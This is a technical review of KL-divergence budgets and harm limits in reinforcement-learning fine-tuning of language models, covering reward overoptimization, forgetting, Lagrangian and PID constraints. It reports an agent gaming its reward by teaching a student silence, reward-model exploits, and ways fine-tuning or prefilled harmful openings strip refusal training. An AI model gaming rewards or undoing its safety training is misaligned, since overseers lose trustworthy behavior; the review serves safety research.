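Both k1 and k3 are correct on average, while k2 is too high here, though it gets close when the two policies are similar. Estimates from k1 vary widely and are sometimes negative, even though a divergence never is. k3 is k1 plus w − 1, a term that averages zero, so adding it doesn't change the mean, and in this example it removes much of the variation.

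In a language model, the program usually computes these quantities token by token. Adding them up gives nats per response, and dividing that total by the response length gives nats per token. Pixelis's target of 0.15 nats per token would be 3.6 nats for a 24-token continuation and 150 nats for a 1,000-token answer. A reader who isn't told which unit a KL budget uses, or how long the responses are, could misread it by a factor of a thousand.

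### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

An estimator that measures drift correctly can still work poorly as a penalty. A developer can either subtract the estimate from each response's reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that the training software differentiates and minimizes. A change in the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often the policy produces that response. The exact gradient includes both effects, but putting the estimate in the reward captures only the change in frequency, and putting it in the loss captures only the change in the estimate.

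The gradient of the k1 estimate averages to zero. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives exactly the intended gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise without restraining the model on average. With k3, neither placement gives the intended gradient.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the four combinations by training two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 mathematics problems. They used fixed values of β from 0.05 to 1.

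| Estimator and placement | What the average update does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Lowers KL(π‖π₀), as intended | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Lowers KL(π‖π₀) but raises KL(π₀‖π) | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Lowers KL(π₀‖π), token by token | Stable |

The last combination matters most in practice because GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, uses it. Developers who use GRPO restrain the divergence in the opposite direction from the usual formula.

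Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable versions at β = 0.05. With k1 in the reward, Qwen's relative improvement over k3 in the loss was 6.21% on mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's relative improvements were 15.94% in mathematics and 3.65% in the sciences. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient, and in a further test on Qwen, both versions beat k3 in the loss.

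The comparison uses the same β throughout, but the same β may not restrain every model equally. Shah and colleagues found that scores fell as β rose, and that models trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference policy, measured by KL(π₀‖π). Some of the gap in scores may therefore come from tighter restraint rather than a worse gradient. Comparing models at equal drift would help settle this, and training to a target KL would be a natural way to do it.

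A controller can't fix a penalty that is in the wrong place. With k1 in the loss, the controller would raise β when the model drifted too far, which would add more noise without reducing the drift.

The experiments also cast some doubt on the need for a penalty in this kind of training, where a program checks each answer. On a code-reasoning task, the run with no KL penalty did best. But training without a penalty was unstable when the model learned from responses written by older versions of itself, as happens in large systems that generate and train at the same time. Both stable versions of the penalty prevented this instability.

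### How far is one nat?

Best-of-n sampling gives a sense of scale without any training. The program draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Rank the reference policy's responses from worst to best on a scale u from 0 to 1. An ordinary response is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, while the best of n has density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence between the two is

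∫ n · uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n · uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. They also showed that the chosen response beats a fresh one from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

| n | Divergence, at most | Win rate, at most |
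|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 94% |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 99.998% |

The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice, as with most long answers. It can be far too high when responses repeat. If a model's only possible responses are yes and no, with equal probability, then picking the better answer from any number of samples gives a KL divergence of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.8 at n = 16. The formula would also be too high for a model that often gives the same stock refusal.

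By this measure, Ziegler and colleagues' target of 6 nats is about as far from the starting model as picking the best of 1,100 responses, and their target of 10 nats is about as far as picking the best of 60,000. Pixelis's 0.15 nats per token adds up to 15 nats over 100 tokens, which corresponds to the best of about 9 million. These comparisons cover only distance, and a trained model that has moved 6 nats may have gained much less reward than best-of-n would at the same distance.

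### Drift and true reward

The main reason for limiting drift in language models is that the reward usually comes from a model that estimates what people want, and its estimates get worse as responses become less like those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues measured this effect. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized responses against a small model and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

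The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues found simple curves for the true reward in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)
reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · ln d).

Here a and b are fitted constants that depend on the size of the small reward model and how much data it was trained on. The true reward peaks where its slope is zero, at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the true reward from best-of-n would peak at a KL of 6.25 nats and return to its starting value at 25 nats.

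Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The curve then predicted the results of a later experiment well, up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's preferences were used in place of true reward, the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

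These curves are the best available basis for choosing a particular target in nats, since a developer who knew a and b could set the target at the peak. But fitting the curves requires measurements of the true reward, and developers have few of those. The peak also moves with the reward model, though it was at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues also varied the penalty coefficient, β. The true reward at a given divergence was about the same whatever the coefficient, so the penalty affected true reward only by making the model settle at a lower divergence, much as stopping the run early would have. The penalty also raised the small model's score at each divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and true reward, and the team left it out of their other reinforcement learning experiments. They warned that the result could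 be sensitive to other training settings. If it holds generally, divergence is what matters and β is just one way to control it. Stopping a run when it reaches the target divergence might work equally well.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare optimization across methods. They added that a small, well-aimed change could alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

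### Drift and forgetting

Training on a new task can also damage abilities a model already had. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that the amount of drift predicts how much the model forgets. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy supplied answers. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less, even without a KL penalty.

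To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much worse it got at recognizing clothing. Divergence from the original network, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%. In language models, divergence accounted for 71%. Lambert quotes the 96% in his textbook, but it comes from the digit experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

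The best predictor was KL(π₀‖π). The usual penalty uses the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π₀), which did nearly as well on the digits, at 93%.

They also offer a reason why reinforcement learning drifts so little. When answers are either right or wrong, the nearest policy that is always right is the original with its wrong answers removed. Its divergence from the original is −ln p, where p is the original chance of a right answer. A model that already solves a problem a quarter of the time needs to move only 1.39 nats to solve it every time. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would almost never have given, which takes many more nats.

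Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. Across two small language models, three training methods and three tasks, the correlation was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. The two teams' figures aren't fully comparable, because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, while Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line through tasks with very different amounts of divergence. Those differences between tasks also make it harder to choose a KL budget. A divergence of 3.0 came with a 14-point drop in accuracy on other tasks in one supervised run on general-knowledge questions, while a divergence of 70.6 came with no drop in a reinforcement learning run on arithmetic puzzles.

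Chen and colleagues also trained models with β set to 0.05 and to zero. The balance between learning and forgetting was about the same at both settings, except for the Llama models on an instruction-following task. They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning mainly to the model learning from its own current responses. Low divergence may then be partly a by-product of learning this way, in which case forcing it down with a penalty would not bring the same benefit.

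Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for a typical range of drift. They gave safety training to Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and to a Mistral model, then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics. They varied the learning rate, the length of training and whether they updated the whole model or a small add-on. Most settings left the model within 0.3 nats per token of where it started. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as drift increased. Larger models held up better, but at around 0.3 nats per token helpfulness nearly collapsed in all the models.

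It is encouraging that one figure fits models of such different sizes. Sabbaghi and colleagues use it as the budget in their method, which trains a model to withstand any later fine-tuning within that distance. However, the figure comes from one fine-tuning task, and the claim that it holds in "most settings" depends on which settings the team tried. It also marks roughly where models break down, so a developer who wants to preserve safety training would need to stay well below it.

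## How much harm can fit inside a KL budget?

A KL budget limits drift on average, so training can use the whole budget to make one rare behavior common. How common it can become depends on the budget and on how rare it was under the reference policy.

### A one-in-a-million event

Sort every possible response into two groups, catastrophic and harmless. Let q be the chance that the reference policy gives a catastrophic response, and p the chance that the trained policy does. The total divergence is the divergence between these group totals plus the average divergence within the groups. The second part can't be negative, so

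p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(π‖π₀).

The maximum rate is the largest p that keeps the left side within the budget. Suppose q is one in a million and the budget is 1 nat. At p = 9.51%, the first term is 0.0951 × ln(95,100) ≈ 1.09, and the second is 0.9049 × ln(0.9049) ≈ −0.09. They add up to 1.00, so the maximum rate is about 9.5%.

| KL budget per response | Reference rate of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
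|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

A policy can reach these worst cases, but only by multiplying the probability of every catastrophic response by the same factor and shrinking all the others proportionally. Ideal training with a KL penalty does this if a faulty reward gives one point for each catastrophic response and nothing for the rest. If catastrophic responses don't get more reward than others, their rate may not rise at all.

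A safer reference policy helps little, because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of q. Making the catastrophe a thousand times rarer under the reference policy only lowers its maximum probability under a 1-nat budget from 9.5% to 5.9%. Guaranteeing that a one-in-a-million event stays below ten in a million would require a budget of about 0.000014 nats. Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 to 10 nats were hundreds of thousands of times larger.

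A small average KL limit can still allow large changes on individual prompts. At 0.1 nats per token, a 138-token answer has a budget of 13.8 nats, enough to make a one-in-a-million response certain. A limit of 0.1 nats per response, averaged over many prompts, allows 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred if there is no drift on the rest.

### Close to the imitator, far from the people

The calculation requires q, which developers rarely know. The reference policy for a language model is usually a model trained to imitate human writing, and any reason to trust it comes from the people it imitates. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that keeping a model close to such an imitator may not keep it close to the people being imitated.

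Part of the reason is that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to an imitator that is close to people and still be infinitely far from people. Suppose people never do some harmful thing and the imitator does it once in a million times. The usual measure of the imitator's quality, KL(people‖imitator), is only 0.000001 nats, which is excellent. A policy trained within 1 nat of the imitator might still do the harmful thing 9.5% of the time, and KL(policy‖people) would be infinite.

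An imitator's data can't rule out some actions that people would never take, so the imitator gives them some probability, especially in new situations. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about this for an ideal Bayesian imitator. This imitator considers every program that might predict people's actions and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler explanations count for more.

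For each of those programs, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some new event, then predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. Until the event, both fit the data equally well. If the longer program needs Δ extra bits to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy, the imitator must give reward-seeking a weight of at least 2^(−Δ) when the event occurs. A policy can therefore switch to seeking reward with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 0.69 nats per extra bit, however trustworthy the people were. (The theorem as printed gives a looser bound of 1.44 nats.)

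Twenty extra bits would correspond to a weight of about one in a million and require 14 nats. A real program would probably need many more bits. A 100-byte program (800 bits) would require about 555 nats, far above any budget in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments. The theorem doesn't establish that a 10-nat budget is unsafe in practice. But switching uses those nats only once, while a per-token budget keeps growing. At 0.15 nats per token, the average that Zhou's Pixelis aims for, the budget would reach 555 nats after 3,700 tokens.

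More training data hardly helps. The event must be unprecedented, and the simplest such event takes longer to describe as the history grows. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The policy can also save its KL budget by imitating people until the event occurs.

### The silent teacher

To look for this behavior in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student and was also the reference policy. Another model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

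The team first tried a fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a weight that worked. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They switched to a hard budget for the whole conversation. At each token, the network chose how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed its outputs with Mixtral's to produce that much divergence.

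With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which count as neutral and earn a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because once a transcript is full of empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent used most of it on the same strategy, with moderate success.

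GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher that had drifted less.

| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mixtral vs. 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Untrained Mixtral vs. 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent vs. 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always give a response that the reference policy gives only about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but was more than 10 nats from real teachers.

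They then doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total budget, which halved the budget per token. Empty messages remained about as frequent with a 10-nat budget and became more frequent with a 20-nat budget. They advise developers to count total KL instead of KL per token. Measured per token, their budgets look tight, at less than 0.08 nats per token of transcript, compared with the 0.3 at which Sabbaghi and colleagues saw helpfulness collapse.

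The experiment supports the claim that a small KL budget can be enough for a lasting change in behavior. It doesn't test the whole theorem, which concerns policies that are simple to describe because they maximize reward, whereas silence is simple whether or not it maximizes reward. The team ran three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little. The experiment also used Mixtral, which is now an old model, and the harm it produced, a silent teacher, is mild.

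As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy with a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the people's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any explanation assigns it. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people would, so any KL budget measured from the imitator also holds for the people. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the agent asks a human for help.

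The idea comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which proves that requests for help become rare over time. Nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the group might leave out the explanation that matters. They also acknowledge that the method could prevent a system from reaching superhuman performance.

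Commenters on the LessWrong page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* debated the principle but added no experiments. One doubted that imitation extrapolates any worse than reward does. Another replied that reward extrapolates further, since people would reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never take themselves. This is a drawback of the approach, because a policy that does only what people might do will miss some good ideas as well as bad ones. A later paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), changes the agent's beliefs about reward instead. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a very large loss as possible, and after a run of high rewards it becomes cautious about untried schemes.

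### Where the drift occurs

Ordinary safety training seems to use its budget early, as the silent teacher did. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two safety-trained models, from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, with versions that had no safety training. They gave both versions harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and measured the divergence between the versions at each token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

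Those tokens determine whether an answer opens with a refusal. The safety-trained Llama model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers started the answers of the Llama model without safety training with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they started the safety-trained models' answers with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share rose from near zero to over 50%.

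Further training can remove this protection quickly. Qi and colleagues trained the safe Llama model on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates the success rate of harmful requests had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. By the two-outcome formula, a change that large needs at least 3.3 nats per response, or 0.011 nats per token over a 300-token answer. The model may well have drifted further than this minimum, but a budget of 0.3 nats per token couldn't rule out such a change.

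Qi and colleagues proposed training models on answers that start harmful and then turn into refusals, which made several attacks less effective. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also extended the effect further into the answer. Its staged training lowered the probability of unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as direct preference optimization, a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

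A model's internal state may reflect harm later in an answer even when its behavior doesn't. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through harmful answers, the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. The model's internal state at those tokens distinguished harmful text more clearly the longer the answer had gone on. A single KL figure can't show any of this. An auditor could learn much more from a developer who reported drift by token position, and separately for harmful requests.

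### When extreme errors are cheap

In the cases so far, the harm has come from a behavior that becomes common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a different failure, in which the reward becomes very high while the model barely changes and gets no better at its task. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

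The failure depends on how often the reward makes extreme errors. Suppose the reference policy has a 1/t³ chance of getting a reward above t, for large t. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. Raising that to once in a thousand adds at least 1 point to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. The policy can gain a point with even less drift by exploiting more extreme errors. With a threshold of a million, it would raise the rate from 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in a million, which requires 0.00003 nats.

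A distribution like this is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, some policy can reach any given average reward within any KL budget, however small. If usefulness has light tails, those policies end up no more useful than the reference. If the chance of a reward above t fell as e⁻ᵗ instead, the first change would require about 1 nat, and using more extreme values wouldn't reduce that amount.

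Light tails are enough to prevent the problem only if the errors are also independent of true usefulness. Under those conditions, and if usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy more and more useful. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent, and suggest this is why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

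To check the tails, they scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with one of the reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case on random text. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. They found no sign of the failure in these models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so better exploits may exist.

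A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rules out this failure. But capping a reward can cause a different problem if the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Other distances

A developer could also replace KL with a measure that charges more for making rare things common. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for the chi-squared divergence,

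χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ( π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 ).

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio minus one. If a response becomes a thousand times more likely, it enters the KL average as only 6.9 but the chi-squared average as 999.

To compare KL and chi-squared limits fairly, suppose a developer sets each one just high enough for the model to match best-of-3 sampling. That takes 0.43 nats of KL or a chi-squared divergence of 0.8. The KL budget would let the probability of a one-in-a-million event rise to 4.4%, while the chi-squared budget would let it rise to 0.09%. The second figure is about fifty times lower, but still about 900 times the original rate. Limits on the probability ratio itself are stricter still.

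Laidlaw and colleagues prove that true reward must improve if the training reward rises by more than √((1 − r²) · χ²) standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the threshold is 0.6 standard deviations. The result also suggests a penalty coefficient of σ · √(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the training reward. This would give the coefficient a meaning outside the training run, but finding r requires measuring the true reward.

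Laidlaw and colleagues also propose comparing how often each policy reaches each situation, which they call its occupancy measure. The usual penalty compares the two policies' actions in each situation, but small changes in action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ greatly for an agent that takes many steps.

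| True reward (higher is better) | Diabetes treatment, thousands | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No restraint | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL between actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared between actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL between occupancy measures | −48.9 | same as for actions |
| Chi-squared between occupancy measures | −47.6 | same as for actions |

The figures are medians over five runs, with occupancy measured over situations and actions together. In the diabetes task, switching to occupancy measures made nearly all the difference, and the choice between KL and chi-squared made little. For the language model, chi-squared's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The team also chose the best coefficient for each method by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually can't do. These experiments therefore support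 chi-squared as a protection against rare events less strongly than the theory does.

One alternative, total variation distance, is worse than KL for this purpose. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. A budget of 1% would let a policy do something catastrophic 1% of the time even if the reference policy never did it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation budget, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize the faulty reward.

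### Resetting the reference

Every guarantee so far assumes a fixed reference policy. Some developers replace the reference during training, which resets the measured KL divergence to zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, the company trained the first of them, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The run therefore had 26 stretches with separate references, and the penalty never measured how far the final model had moved from the original.

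Suppose a developer allows 1 nat per stretch of training and a faulty reward favors the one-in-a-million catastrophe. The catastrophe's rate can rise to 9.5% in the first stretch. If each later stretch is measured from the policy at the end of the previous one, the rate can reach 68% in the second and 100% in the third. The policy is then 13.8 nats from the original model, even though it stayed within 1 nat of its reference in every stretch.

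Developers have good reason to reset the reference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that with a fixed reference, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm can become extremely slow even when it starts from a good model. The penalty must be weak enough for the policy to reach the best responses, but a penalty that weak may let the policy nearly stop producing them early in training, even as the average reward rises. With resets, a strong penalty can keep each step small, and the steps still add up to a near-optimal policy.

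The same property defeats a safety limit, because if small steps can reach the policy with the highest reward, they can also reach it when the reward is wrong. Huang and colleagues study learning efficiency, not safety, and their guarantees cover simplified models. A developer can still get both efficient learning and a safety limit by resetting the reference for training and measuring total drift from a saved copy of the original model.

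### What a KL budget guarantees

If the reference policy never produces some outcome, any policy with a finite KL divergence from it never produces that outcome either, because the ratio of their probabilities would otherwise be infinite. This is the firmest guarantee a KL budget gives, and it holds for any finite budget. It rules out very little in a language model because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, such models usually give every token some probability, even if the probability of a whole sequence is extremely small.

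For outcomes that are merely unlikely, the budget guarantees the rates in the first table if it covers the whole response and the reference rate is known. It protects ordinary behavior better. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probability of any outcome can change by at most √(KL/2). With 0.1 nats, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly must still answer at least 68% correctly. With 1 nat, the largest possible change is 71 percentage points, and at 2 nats or more the inequality sets no limit.

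The direction of the divergence also matters. The penalty commonly used with GRPO limits KL(π₀‖π), which averages over the reference policy's responses, so new behavior hardly increases it. For the one-in-a-million event, a budget of 0.1 nats in that direction allows a rate of 9.5%, and 1 nat allows 63%. Such a budget even allows outcomes that were impossible under the reference policy.

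## How does a limit on expected harm work?

A limit on expected harm, such as Safety Gym's limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, restricts harm directly, whereas a KL budget does so indirectly, by keeping a model close to one the developer trusts.

The framework for such limits, the constrained Markov decision process, is older than modern AI training. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, considered a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller optimizes one objective subject to limits on the others. In AI training the reward is usually the objective, and harm is what the developer limits:

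maximize E[ Σ r(s, a) ] subject to E[ Σ c(s, a) ] ≤ d.

Each sum runs over the steps of an episode, and E is the average over episodes.

Many versions of the problem, including the one that Wachi and colleagues present as among the most popular, also discount later costs by multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ. Discounting changes how much unsafe behavior a given limit allows. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the weights add up to about 100 instead of 1,000. If an agent spreads its unsafe steps evenly, a limit of 25 then allows it to be unsafe a quarter of the time, compared with 2.5% without discounting.

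### The training loop

The standard method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Average the total cost over those episodes.
3. Raise the Lagrange multiplier if the average is above the limit, and lower it if the average is below.
4. Update the policy to increase reward minus the multiplier times cost.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". Suppose the limit is 25, the measured harm is 40 and the step size is 0.035. The multiplier rises by 0.035 × (40 − 25) = 0.525, so a multiplier of 1 becomes 1.525. The next policy update then subtracts 1.525 points of reward for each unsafe step.

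A large multiplier λ can make the policy updates so big that training becomes unstable. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) therefore divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. Reward and cost then have equal weight at λ = 1, and at λ = 1.525 cost has about 60% of the weight.

The step size still has to suit the scale of the reward. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by measuring how strongly reward and cost each affect the policy's updates and rescaling the cost to match. In a simple navigation task, training was then almost identical whether the rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

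Ray and colleagues tested the loop on 18 Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25. Combined with PPO, it removed about 97% of the overshoot that PPO produced without a limit, but kept only 24% of the reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, which calculates a penalty from scratch at each update, kept 78% of the reward but removed only 41% of the overshoot. A robot can meet a limit on harm without doing its job, for example by barely moving. Results were worst for a four-legged robot, which learned to move well without a limit but earned almost nothing with one.

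### Overshoot and PID control

The plain multiplier adds up all past overshoot, so it responds late. It keeps rising while cost is above the limit, and by the time cost gets back to the limit, the multiplier is so high that cost keeps falling. The multiplier falls only while cost is below the limit, and it is still falling when cost starts to rise again. Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most Safety Gym tasks.

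They replaced the plain update with a PID controller, like the one that Zhou used for drift in Pixelis:

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂).

Δ is the current overshoot, J_c(π) − d. I is the running total of overshoot, which can't go below zero, and ∂ is the increase in J_c(π) since the last update, or zero if J_c(π) fell. If K_P and K_D are zero, the formula reduces to the plain update with step size K_I.

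The table compares the plain update with the PID controller for a limit of 25. Both start from a cost of 25 and a multiplier of zero, and both use the same invented costs. The plain update has a step size of 0.035, and the PID controller has K_I = 0.035, K_P = 0.05 and K_D = 0.02.

| Update | Cost | Plain multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 45 | 1.23 | 2.33 |
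| 3 | 30 | 1.40 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.23 | 0.98 |

The PID multiplier and the cost both peak at the second update, and by the fourth the multiplier has fallen by more than half. The plain multiplier peaks at the third update and has barely fallen by the fourth.

Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term (K_P) damped most of the oscillation. In all four tasks where they compared many step sizes, it reduced total violations during training at every step size below 0.1. A large step size also stopped the oscillation by itself, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot received less reward. The derivative term (K_D) prevented overshoot in another test and slowed the rise in harm as it approached the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

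Later evidence is mixed. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for vision-based agents, costs fluctuated around the limit with the plain update, while the PID version met the limit consistently and usually beat the other methods. But *CSPO* (2026) points out that PID control adds settings to tune, and *LOCU* (2026) found that when several limits applied at once, only a narrow range of those settings kept costs fairly steady. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller that estimates the disturbance to cost as the policy changes and compensates for it.

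These settings affect how smoothly training reaches the limit. They matter much less to an outsider than the limit does, because a developer can change them without changing what the model is supposed to do.

### What a cost of 25 counts

Unsafe steps in Safety Gym include those where a robot enters a marked danger zone, touches a fragile vase or a pillar, presses the wrong button, or runs into a moving object. A robot that stands in a danger zone for 25 steps gets the same harm score as one that hits 25 vases. If a robot does two unsafe things on the same step, that step still adds only 1 to its score. The easier version of the Goal task, where a robot has to reach a series of places, also has a vase that the robot can hit without adding to its score.

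The limit's unit is clear enough, but nothing in the tasks makes 25 the right value. Ray and colleagues, who used 25 throughout, describe the limit as "a human-selected hyperparameter", and their software lets the user choose it. Stooke and colleagues used limits from 25 to 200 on tasks from the same collection.

The unit of harm also varies between benchmarks. *CRAX* (2026) records some breaches as yes-or-no, such as exceeding a speed limit, and measures others by their size, such as how far a robot rises above a permitted height. In the second case, a total of 25 could mean many small breaches or a few large ones.

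Ray and colleagues justify limits by arguing that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which lowering the measured harm no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. This is reasonable for a bridge that has to carry a certain load. It is less convincing for broken vases, because breaking 10 is better than breaking 25, yet an algorithm with a limit of 25 treats the two outcomes as equally good.

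### The same limit in eight tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a given limit reduces reward. They used eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four, a simple robot moves around a plane while avoiding certain areas or objects. In the other four, a simulated body runs as fast as it can under a speed limit.

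For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, using ten random seeds for each multiplier. These 2,000 runs gave a trade-off curve of reward against cost for each task. They used the curves to estimate the fixed multiplier that should match a chosen limit, then compared it with the plain update and a PID controller at two limits per task. The comparison took another 480 runs.

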